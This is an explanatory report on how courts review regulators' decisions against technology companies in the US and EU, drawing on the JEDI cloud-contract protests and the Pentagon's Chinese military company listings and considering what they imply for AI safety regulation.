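# How technology companies challenge oversight decisions in court, and what that means for AI safety rules

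## How courts review a regulator's decision

Technology companies regularly ask judges to overturn decisions by public bodies, such as a competition authority's fine on a chipmaker or a defence ministry's ban on a supplier. Courts in the United States and Europe have handled disputes like these for decades, and by 2026 the companies involved included the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A government that restricted an AI model on safety grounds would probably face challenges in the same courts, under mostly the same rules.

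An oversight decision is a binding act by a public body about a particular company, such as a fine, an order or an exclusion from contracts. In judicial review, a court checks whether that body acted lawfully. The judge does not normally decide the matter afresh, so a court can uphold a decision it thinks unwise, or strike down a sensible one because officials explained it badly.

A decision is enforceable, meaning it takes effect in practice, only if it survives in court, binds the company during a case that can take years, and ends with the company paying the fine or changing its conduct. A regulator can achieve one of these and fail at another. In December 2021 a US federal board approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, but a county and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court cancelled the approval. The board won in the Supreme Court in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition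 v. Eagle County* (2025), but by then three and a half years had passed and nobody had started building.

### Getting a case before a judge

Anyone who sues needs standing, meaning a stake of their own in the outcome. In US federal courts, the challenger must show a concrete injury that the decision caused and a ruling could repair. A company facing a fine or a ban meets this test easily, but rivals, users and advocacy groups have a harder time. Similarly, under EU law, the addressee of a decision may always sue, while others usually have to show that it concerns them directly and individually.

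Which court hears a challenge depends on who made the decision. In the United States the default is a federal district court, the ordinary trial court, but Congress has sent challenges to many agencies' decisions straight to a court of appeals. In the EU, a company challenges a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, in the General Court in Luxembourg and can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Challenges to a national regulator go to that country's own courts, even when the regulator was applying EU law.

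A company has two months and ten days to challenge a Commission decision. The general US limit is six years, though many statutes set a much shorter one. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the time limit for challenging a general rule starts when the rule injures the plaintiff. *After Chevron*, by the law-firm authors Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, points out that this exposes even old rules to new lawsuits.

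The decision must also be final, meaning that officials have finished deliberating and the result has legal consequences. A company cannot sue over a draft, or over the Commission's formal list of accusations in a competition case. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general US statute on how agencies act and how courts review them, a decision counts as final even if the company could still appeal to a more senior official. An agency that wants the company to appeal internally before suing must require this by rule and keep the decision from taking effect during the appeal.

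### The American tests

The Act's grounds for striking down a decision are in section 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. A court must set aside agency action that violates the Constitution, exceeds the powers Congress granted, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary," "capricious," or "an abuse of discretion." If the agency held a formal hearing, its factual findings must be supported by "substantial evidence."

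Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must first identify the statute that authorises the agency, work out how far that authority extends, and check that the agency stayed within it. Only then should they ask whether the agency used its power reasonably. The first inquiry is strict because judges interpret statutes for themselves. They review reasonableness deferentially, giving weight to the agency's judgment and requiring only a reasonable decision with a reasonable explanation.

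For that second inquiry, the judge relies on the administrative record, which is the set of documents the agency had before it when it decided. There is usually no trial or new witness testimony. A company generally cannot introduce an expert report that it never gave the agency, and the agency's lawyers cannot defend the decision with reasons that nobody wrote down at the time. The Act also directs courts to review the "whole record", so officials cannot hand over only the pages that support their decision.

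The leading case on the reasons an agency must give for its decisions is about car safety. In the early 1980s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration withdrew a rule that required automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the withdrawal was arbitrary and capricious because the agency had given no adequate basis or explanation for it. The agency had to either consider the matter further or keep or amend the rule in line with its own analysis.

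Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, sets out the test the justices used. An agency fails it in four ways:

- by relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- by ignoring an important aspect of the problem;
- by giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence;
- by reaching a conclusion too implausible to pass as expert judgment.

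An agency that changes its position also has to acknowledge the change and explain it. This matters to companies that regulators treat differently after an election.

The Supreme Court still relied on both duties in 2024 and 2025. Pierce, who wants them kept, thinks they are less secure than this suggests. The Act's text requires much less than State Farm does, and a majority of the current justices put great weight on text. The Act also does not cover the President, who is not an "agency", so it is unclear whether an order directly from the White House has to meet the State Farm standard.

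### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Between 1984 and 2024, agencies had an extra advantage when a statute was unclear. It came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over whether "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act meant each polluting machine in a plant or the whole plant. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If Congress had, the court followed its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

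The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on board, and the appeals court had upheld the rule on that basis. By six votes to three, the justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to use independent judgment to find the best reading of a statute. Courts can still find the agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency adopted it early and held it consistently, but they don't have to follow it.

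The change is narrower than much of the commentary at the time implied. It concerns the reading of statutes. Review of an agency's fact-finding and policy choices stays deferential, because section 706 makes it so. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron also stand. And sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. The Supreme Court listed some forms this takes: a statute may tell an agency to define a term, or to fill in the details of a scheme, or to act where "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of its examples is a law requiring reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the Commission itself defines by regulation. In such cases the court fixes the outer limits of the power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. (A separate doctrine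 demands clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic and political significance.)

Justice Kagan, dissenting, doubted that judges could separate questions of law from questions of expertise. One of her examples, reproduced in *Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2025), is whether a certain polymer counts as a "protein" under a public health statute. This is formally a question about a word, but she thought few judges would feel confident answering it.

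Seven County shows how much courts still defer to regulators. The appeals court had faulted the railway board's 3,600-page environmental report for not fully analysing the extra oil drilling and refining that the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed, with no justice dissenting from the result. The majority held that courts should not micromanage an agency's choices about the depth and scope of such a study if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The National Law Review reconciled this with Loper Bright by noting that nobody in the railway case disputed the meaning of an ambiguous term. The dispute was about facts and scientific prediction, where courts are "most deferential".

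### What the win rates show

Before 2024, the standard figures on how often courts upheld agency interpretations came from *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker. It covered 1,558 interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71% of them, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied Chevron than when they did not.

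*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) counted 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Courts upheld agencies' readings of their statutes 57% of the time, and the result depended heavily on how the court classified the statute.

| How the court resolved the meaning | Cases | Agency's reading won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
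| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All | 91 | 52 (57%) |

The agencies' 89% win rate is probably the most useful figure for anyone drafting a law that a regulator will have to defend, but it rests on 18 cases, and judges partly shape the category by deciding which statutes belong in it. A win also means only that the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, and courts still struck down a few of the rules for other reasons.

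Goodwin and Holm work for an advocacy group that favours regulation. Ryan Mulvey, one of the lawyers on the winning side's brief in Loper Bright, replied to them in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). Mulvey accepts that agencies now win less often and sees this as a sign that Chevron had encouraged them to overstep. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the decline is good.

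It is less clear that agencies' win rates have fallen much since Loper Bright. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published federal cases from 1875 to 2020, and found no consistent link between the deference rule in force and how often agencies won. One explanation is that busy judges tend to defer in routine cases whatever the doctrine, and find a way around it in cases they care about. Another is that agencies take bolder positions when they expect deference, which would hide a real effect. The data end before Loper Bright. In January 2026, a Justice Department tax litigator quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* described agency win rates since the ruling as "pretty consistent".

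*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that in the first six months after that decision, lower federal courts struck down new general rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions, including orders in individual cases, more than 60% of the time. Craig cautions that many of the rules were vulnerable anyway. Still, an oversight decision about one company belongs to the group that courts upheld more often.

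### Suspending and cancelling a decision in the United States

Filing a lawsuit does not by itself suspend an agency's decision. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets the agency postpone the decision's effective date, and lets the court do so if necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Judges deciding whether to grant such a stay weigh four factors: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect the other parties, and where the public interest lies. Lost customers or a damaged reputation may count as irreparable harm, but financial losses the company could later recover usually do not.

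If the company wins, the court usually sets the decision aside and sends the matter back to the agency. The court does not write a replacement, and the agency can often reach the same result again with better reasons. Sometimes a judge sends a decision back but leaves it in force while the agency repairs it. After Seven County, a flawed environmental report does not necessarily undo the approval that rests on it, unless there is reason to think a fuller report might have changed the agency's decision.

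In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. It did not change courts' power to set aside agency action under section 706, which, as Hickman and colleagues note, can have the same effect. The distinction hardly matters for an order against a single company, but it means that one successful challenger can still get an industry-wide rule set aside for everyone.

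### The European Union

In the EU courts in Luxembourg, the main way to challenge a decision is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The grounds resemble the American ones: lack of power, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of any rule applying them, and misuse of powers. Missing or contradictory reasons count as a procedural breach. The Commission cannot supply or correct its reasons in court, but the company may bring evidence it never showed the Commission.

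EU judges review questions of law fully. They review complex economic or technical assessments more lightly, looking for manifest errors without substituting their own assessment for the Commission's. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that even under this lighter review, judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it. In competition cases, the Commission must also prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt.

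In competition cases, however, the EU courts have what the treaties call unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so judges can cancel a fine or replace the Commission's figure with a lower or higher one. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF. This power covers only the amount. If judges annul the finding of infringement, they cannot write a new one, but the Commission may decide again if time limits allow.

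In the EU courts, bringing an action also does not suspend the decision. To have it suspended, the company must show a plausible case and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment. The judge then balances the interests at stake. The Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment of a fine until the case ends, so a decade can pass before the company pays. National courts have their own tests for suspending a national regulator's order, and Ireland's matters most for data protection.

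### Who has to go first

Most of these rules are designed for cases where the authority decides and the company then sues. A Commission order binds the company from the day it is notified, so delay hurts the company unless it wins a suspension.

In other systems the authority must first prove its case to a judge. The US Justice Department cannot declare a company an illegal monopolist; it has to sue. The Supreme Court has also limited the fines that agencies can impose through in-house judges. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020. The judge found against Google in August 2024 and ruled on remedies in September 2025, so for almost five years no order in the case required Google to change anything. The slower process does give the government a firmer set of facts, because an appeals court will normally overturn a trial judge's factual findings only if they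 are clearly wrong.

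## The JEDI cloud contract: suing over a lost government bid

A company that objects to a US agency's choice of supplier has to challenge it after the agency has acted. Unlike most companies that sue the government, a losing bidder that complains quickly enough to the right office can normally get work on the contract stopped until that office decides. This delay can matter more than the final ruling. Between 2018 and 2021, Oracle and Amazon each challenged JEDI, a Defense Department cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Neither company won a final judgment, but the department cancelled the contract anyway.

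### How a bid protest works

A bid protest is a legal challenge to how a US agency designed or awarded a contract. Filing with the agency itself is cheapest, and the contracting officer (the official who runs the purchase) or someone more senior reviews the protest.

A company can also file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that audits federal spending. If it objects to the terms of the competition, it must protest before bids are due. If it objects to the award, it generally has ten days from learning of the problem. GAO then has 100 days to decide. Its decisions are recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them. GAO reported in November 2026 that agencies had fully implemented every recommendation from the previous fiscal year, and that it had met every deadline after extending some by up to 43 days because of a government shutdown.

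The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 created the automatic pause. If a protest reaches GAO before the award, the agency may not award the contract while GAO considers the case. If the protest comes soon after the award (usually within ten days, or within five days of the meeting where the agency explains its choice), the agency must tell the winner to stop work. The protester does not have to show that it is likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm.

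An agency can override the pause if it finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances require the work to continue or, after an award, that continuing is in the best interests of the United States. The protester can contest the override in court. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, made this easier in 2026 by holding that the protester does not need to pass the usual four-factor test for an injunction. Law360's *Top Gov't Contracting Decisions Of 2026* (2026) listed the ruling among the year's most consequential for contractors.

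The remaining route is the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which hears contract and money claims against the federal government. A company can go there directly or after losing at GAO. Filing there doesn't automatically pause the contract, so the company has to ask the judge for an injunction. The judge reviews the agency's record under the same "arbitrary and capricious" test that applies to other agency decisions. Besides proving a mistake, the company must show prejudice, meaning that it had a "substantial chance" of winning the contract without the mistake. Either side can appeal to the Federal Circuit. Protests at the court rose from 123 in fiscal year 2022 to 266 in fiscal year 2024, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*.

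### Why most successful protests end without a ruling

GAO handles many more. These are its totals for five fiscal years, as set out in Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025):

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
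| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

To "sustain" a protest is to uphold it. In 2025 GAO sustained only 14% of the protests that it decided on the merits, but 52% of protests ended in some form of relief for the company. GAO calls this second figure the effectiveness rate. (The high sustain rate in 2023 came largely from one government-wide IT competition, in which GAO upheld dozens of protests at once.)

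The two rates differ so much because agencies often take corrective action before GAO issues a ruling, for example by re-evaluating the bids or rewriting the terms of the competition. Only the effectiveness rate counts these cases. GAO (2025) explains that corrective action is why many protests never reach a ruling on the merits. By rough arithmetic, about 800 protests in 2025 brought the protesting company some relief without a GAO ruling in its favour.

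The concessions probably also lower the sustain rate. Officials who see that they made a mistake have good reason to fix it early, which leaves GAO to rule mostly on the weaker protests. GAO sometimes encourages early fixes by having one of its lawyers tell the parties how the case is likely to end. It used this and similar forms of mediation in 53 cases in 2025, about 30% fewer than the year before, according to Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025).

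But a protester can get "relief" without getting the contract. An agency that re-evaluates the bids can pick the same winner again, as the Defense Department did with JEDI.

### Oracle's challenge to the design

On 26 July 2018, the Defense Department asked for bids on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. It wanted to bring its scattered computing systems together on one commercial cloud, supplied by one company for up to ten years. Oracle's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, put the contract's value at up to $10 billion.

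Bidders first had to pass several "gates". Gate 1.2 required at least three existing data centres in the United States, each at least 150 miles from the others. Certain services at those centres had to hold FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, which certifies that a cloud product meets a government security standard. The department treated this as the minimum even for its least sensitive data. Oracle could not meet this requirement when bids were due.

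Oracle protested to GAO, lost, and sued in the Court of Federal Claims on 6 December 2018. It argued that Gate 1.2 was unlawful and that the department should have split the work among several suppliers. It also alleged that conflicts of interest had tainted the competition. The contracting officer had investigated these conflicts and found that they had not affected the competition's integrity, and the court accepted her finding.

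Oracle had a better argument about splitting the work among suppliers. US law generally forbids an agency to give one supplier a contract of this type worth more than about $100 million unless a senior official finds that an exception applies. An Under Secretary of Defense had relied on the exception for contracts that set fixed prices for specific tasks. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (Bruggink, 2019), the trial judge held that this exception did not fit because cloud technology changes constantly, so the department would end up ordering services that nobody could have described or priced when it signed the contract.

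Oracle lost anyway, because the judge found that the mistake had not harmed the company. He reasoned that the department would have kept its minimum security requirements whether it hired one supplier or several, since spreading the data across more clouds would, if anything, have made it harder to protect. Oracle would therefore still have failed Gate 1.2. The Federal Circuit agreed in September 2020 in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (Bryson, 2020).

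Oracle's *Supplemental Brief* (2021) argued that nothing in the record showed the department would keep the same gates if a court forced it to redesign the contract. This is a fair point about the gates in general, and the trial judge accepted that the plan for a single supplier might have shaped some of them. The objection is weaker for Gate 1.2, because an official who helped design that requirement had written a memorandum explaining why the department could not trust a bidder's data centres without FedRAMP Moderate authorisation. The court relied on the memorandum both to uphold the gate and to find the department's legal error harmless.

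Oracle also argued that the gate was a "qualification requirement", which would have needed a separate written justification. The court held that Oracle raised this argument too late, because bidding had already closed, and that it was wrong in any case.

### Amazon's injunction

The department chose Microsoft on 25 October 2019. Amazon Web Services, which called itself the "consensus frontrunner" in its *Complaint*, skipped GAO and sued in the Court of Federal Claims on 22 November. It argued that officials had misjudged the bids, and that President Trump had interfered because he saw Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, as a political enemy.

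Amazon asked for an injunction in January 2020, and Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith granted it on 13 February. *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. United States* (Campbell-Smith, 2020), the opinion published in March, concerns one item in the evaluation. Bidders had to price a series of hypothetical workloads. For Price Scenario 6, they had to assume that all the data was "highly accessible", which the department had defined as "online and replicated storage". Online storage meant that software could reach the data immediately, without human intervention.

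Amazon said that Microsoft had priced a different kind of storage. The public version of the ruling blacks out which kind. The department's price evaluators had noticed that the two companies proposed different storage and gave this as a reason their prices were so far apart. The department still rated Microsoft's approach "technically feasible".

The government's lawyers argued that Microsoft's storage was immediately accessible in practice, whatever its marketing name. This was technically plausible, but the argument failed because they could not point to anything in the record showing that officials had reached this conclusion when they compared the bids. The lawyers also argued that Amazon's bid had the same flaw, but Amazon could point to evidence that its bid relied mainly on online storage.

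Campbell-Smith concluded that Amazon could probably prove an error and prejudice. She stopped work on the contract and required Amazon to put up $42 million in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. She did not rule on political bias (Washington Technology, *Judge says AWS likely to win JEDI protest*, 2020).

### Re-evaluation and cancellation

The department then asked the court for a chance to reconsider the award, and in September 2020 it chose Microsoft again. Fortune (2020) reported that Amazon called the original decision "flawed, biased and politically corrupted" and said the re-evaluation was only an attempt to validate it. The injunction remained in force, so Microsoft still could not go ahead with the work.

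The claim about Trump was harder to resolve. The department's inspector general reported in April 2020 that senior Pentagon leaders did not appear to have pressured the officials who picked Microsoft. But the White House had restricted what witnesses could say about its communications, so the inspector general could not determine whether the White House had tried to influence the award. Amazon wanted to question Trump and several defence officials under oath.

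The Justice Department and Microsoft asked the judge to throw out this part of the case, arguing that Amazon should have complained about bias before it lost. She refused in April 2021. By then, as ITPro's *US judge refuses to dismiss AWS claims that Trump interfered* noted, government statements had suggested that the Pentagon might scrap the whole project.

The Department of Defense cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021, saying that its needs had changed and the contract no longer met them. This was probably partly true, since the design was three years old and the department now wanted several suppliers. But in January it had warned Congress that a long fight over Amazon's interference claim could put JEDI's future in doubt, so the litigation was very likely a large part of the reason.

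Amazon's case ended without a final judgment, so no court decided whether Microsoft's bid met the storage requirement or whether Trump had interfered. Amazon had won one provisional ruling, on one pricing scenario, which held up the work for nearly 17 months. The Supreme Court declined to hear Oracle's case in October 2021.

In December 2022, more than four years after first asking for bids on JEDI, the department awarded a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four compete for individual orders, up to a combined maximum of $9 billion. Oracle had lost at GAO and in two courts, but it got a place on the kind of multi-supplier contract it had asked for.

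Companies also go to court to defend contracts they have won. In March 2026, Amazon asked to join a Court of Federal Claims case in which another company, G2 Ops, was protesting Amazon's Defense Department cloud order, worth up to $9 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Moves to Shield Cloud Services Order From G2 Challenge* (2026).

### Palantir and Percipient.ai

Oracle and Amazon had both competed for JEDI, or tried to. In two other cases, companies said an agency had ignored a product already on the market.

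Since 1994, US law has required agencies to buy commercial products where practicable instead of paying someone to develop new ones. Palantir, a data-analysis company, sued the Army under this law after the Army asked for bids in 2015 to develop a new version of its battlefield intelligence system. Palantir said that it already sold software that could do the job, but that the Army's terms did not allow bidders to offer a finished product.

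GAO rejected Palantir's protest in 2016, but the Court of Federal Claims ruled for the company that October in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*. Although the Army had done market research, its record contained no reasoned finding on whether commercial products could meet its needs. The court barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had properly considered the question, and the Federal Circuit affirmed the ruling in 2018. The ruling did not require the Army to buy from Palantir, but the Army chose Palantir's software in 2019, in a deal potentially worth more than $800 million.

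Percipient.ai, which sells AI software for analysing images, tried to use the same law against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that interprets satellite imagery. The agency had ordered a large system from the contractor CACI. Percipient did not bid because its product covered only part of what the agency wanted. It hoped to supply that part as a subcontractor, and sued when the agency let CACI develop its own software instead.

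The courts never decided whether the agency had broken the law, because the outcome depended on whether Percipient could sue. The statute lets an "interested party" object to the terms of a competition, to an award, or to any alleged legal violation "in connection with a procurement". In June 2024 a three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit ruled for Percipient by two votes to one. In November the court vacated that decision in *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2024) so that all its active judges could rehear the question of who counts as an interested party.

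On 28 August 2025, the full Federal Circuit ruled against Percipient by seven votes to four. It held that only actual or prospective bidders can protest, even if the complaint is about a legal violation rather than the award itself. The four dissenters thought this made the statute's third category nearly pointless and would have allowed protests from anyone with an interest in the alleged violation, as Inside Government Contracts' *En Banc Decision in Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025) explains. On 12 January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*.

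The majority's rule keeps the number of possible protesters manageable, but it prevents suppliers like Percipient from suing, and they are the companies with a reason to complain. A contractor that builds its own software has no reason to complain that the agency should have bought someone else's. The rule particularly affects AI developers, because many of them sell to the government through a larger contractor's system. Palantir could sue because it wanted to enter the competition whose terms it challenged.

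### How far the comparison with safety decisions goes

A buyer's choice between vendors is not a finding that a product is unsafe. Campbell-Smith's ruling was about whether officials had followed their own instructions to bidders. The Defense Department did not need to show that Amazon's cloud was dangerous in order to prefer Microsoft's, and Amazon remained free to sell the same service to everyone else, including other parts of the government. An order to take an AI model off the market would need evidence about the model itself, and would cut the developer off from customers who still wanted it. (The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chains was also not a choice between bids.)

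The Defense Department could abandon JEDI and buy cloud services another way, but a regulator that dropped a safety order because the litigation had become too slow or embarrassing would leave the product in use.

Gate 1.2 is the closest thing in these cases to a safety rule. It was a security standard for every bidder, and two courts upheld it because an official had written down why the department needed it. An agency could similarly require AI suppliers to pass specified safety tests before they bid. Courts would probably defer to the requirement if the agency explained it well, but it would apply only to companies that wanted that agency's business.

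## Xiaomi and Hesai: contesting the Chinese military company label

The US Defense Department also publishes a list of "Chinese military companies". Unlike the choice of Microsoft over Amazon for JEDI, a listing implies that a company is dangerous, and it can drive away customers who never deal with the Pentagon. Several companies have sued to get off the list since 2021. The phone maker Xiaomi got off in about four months. Hesai, which makes lidar (sensors that measure distance with light) for cars, won its appeal in August 2026 but stayed on the list.

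### How a company ends up on the list

In 1998 Congress told the Department of Defense to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, but the Department published its first list only in June 2020. Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal year 2021 now requires a list every year through 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). The June 2026 list had 188 entries, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). The additions included AI, robotics and semiconductor companies, according to Cleary's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026).

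A company qualifies as a Chinese military company if it operates in the United States, even indirectly, engages in commercial business, and meets at least one of two tests. It can have ties of ownership, control or affiliation to the People's Liberation Army or certain Chinese state bodies, or it can be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies into military work. Contributors include companies that knowingly receive government help through science programmes that China's military planners started.

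Section 1260H began as a reporting requirement, and Congress added penalties later. Since 30 June 2026 the Department of Defense may not sign or renew contracts with a listed company. From 2027 its contractors may not supply certain products that include a listed company's goods or services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best-Value Awards* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security faces a similar contract ban, and the Department of Energy may not give listed companies certain grants and loans. Private customers may still buy from a listed company, though many stop.

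The law does not expressly require the Department to notify a company before listing it. The Department listed DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, without notice in October 2022, rejected the company's petition for removal, and relisted it without notice in January 2024 and January 2025.

*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), an opinion by James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, describes how the Department listed WuXi, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug companies, as a Chinese military company. In October 2025 the deputy defence secretary wrote to Congress that WuXi belonged on the list. WuXi, unaware of the letter, met officials in November to argue that it did not. The Department posted a list naming WuXi in February 2026, withdrew it about an hour later, and posted the final version in June.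 It published a one-sentence reason, and WuXi saw the 23-page report behind it only after suing.

### Xiaomi's two-page file

The Department listed Xiaomi under the 1998 law on 14 January 2021, without explanation. At the time, an executive order barred Americans from buying listed companies' shares and gave existing holders a year to sell. Xiaomi sued two weeks later, and the government produced its two-page decision memo only after that.

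The memo relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which the Department considered essential to modern military operations, and a Chinese ministry that helps manage military-civil fusion had recognised Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing on 12 March, three days before the share ban was due to start. The memo had quoted the legal definition, stated the two facts and concluded, without explanation, that Xiaomi met the criteria. It had also misquoted the definition, making it broader. The law covered companies that an affiliate of China's defence industry owned or controlled, but the memo treated affiliation with that industry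 as enough.

The two sides also disagreed about what "affiliated" meant. The government wanted it to cover companies with a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics". Contreras chose Xiaomi's definition, under which a company is affiliated with another entity only if that entity effectively controls it or the two have common ownership. The Defense Department used much the same definition in other regulations. Xiaomi's co-founders held about three-quarters of its voting rights, and nothing suggested that the army or a ministry controlled them.

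The evidence would have been too weak anyway. Xiaomi's competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI, so the Department's reasoning would have covered any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. Lei's award had gone to more than 500 entrepreneurs since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a chili sauce maker.

Xiaomi also had to show irreparable harm. Its shares had lost about $10 billion in value in a month, and customers were leaving. The US government has sovereign immunity, so companies normally cannot sue it for damages. Contreras therefore held that serious financial losses were irreparable.

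The Treasury confirmed two days later that Americans could keep trading the shares, according to Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*. In May the two sides submitted *Proposed Order, Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), and the court ended the listing that month. Contreras also granted Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, an injunction in May. In June President Biden moved the share ban to a separate Treasury list, so the Pentagon's label no longer determines whether Americans may invest in a company.

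### How much evidence was enough

Hesai's first listing, in January 2024, also looked weak. After Hesai sued, government lawyers concluded that they could not win, according to a Financial Times report cited in WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. In October 2024 the Department withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company on additional grounds, with new evidence.

In July 2025, trial court judge Paul Friedman upheld Hesai's second listing. The evidence included an article suggesting a link between Hesai and China Electronics Technology Group, a company founded to supply the Chinese military. The Department had added the article to the record three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment. Friedman still considered it because an official swore that the Department had relied on it when deciding and had left it out of the record by mistake, as Export Compliance Daily's *DC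 Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports.

Friedman ruled against DJI that September. The company appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) on 14 August 2026. One dispute was whether DJI was "receiving assistance" from the Chinese government. China's main economic planning commission had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers. The Department's source for the benefits of this status was a single news article, which described cash subsidies, tax breaks and money from state funds.

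DJI argued that the article showed only that it was eligible for these benefits. The judges thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them, and said the threshold for substantial evidence "is not high". DJI's lawyers wrote that the company had never received anything through the scheme, but the court would not weigh a lawyer's assertion against the record.

So one article was enough against DJI, although a government award and an investment plan had not been enough against Xiaomi. The main reason is that the article was relevant to the legal test, because the newer law covers state assistance and the article described subsidies that came with the status. Lei's award did not show who controlled Xiaomi. DJI also did not dispute that the planning commission was part of China's military planning apparatus, while Xiaomi had presented evidence against the supposed military significance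 of the award.

The record in WuXi's case ran to more than 4,800 pages, but Boasberg suspended the listing on 7 August 2026 because officials had misread it. They reported that a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, when 5.32% was actually the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi stock. WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth more than 40 times the fund's total assets, and that the real holding was about 0.001%.

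The Department had also linked WuXi to the Chinese military through drug studies at university and army hospitals. The report said WuXi ran these studies in partnership with the institutions, but the source listed it only as a third-party laboratory. Boasberg pointed out that the same source listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for one study, so by the Department's logic Michigan could be a Chinese military company too.

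Both Contreras and Boasberg accepted that courts owe officials extra deference on national security. That deference protects officials' judgments about how much a tie to the Chinese state matters, but it doesn't protect claims that their cited sources don't support.

### Which definitions courts read broadly

Judges have treated the law's main terms quite differently:

| Wording in the law | How judges have treated it | Case |
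|---|---|---|
| "Affiliated with" (1998 law, as amended) | Narrowly: effective control or common ownership | Xiaomi |
| "Affiliated with" (current law) | More broadly: a "close formal or informal association", but officials must explain why the link is close | WuXi |
| "Owned by" | Narrowly: some control, beyond just holding shares | DJI, trial court |
| "Receiving assistance" | Generously: a status that normally brings subsidies is enough | DJI, appeal |
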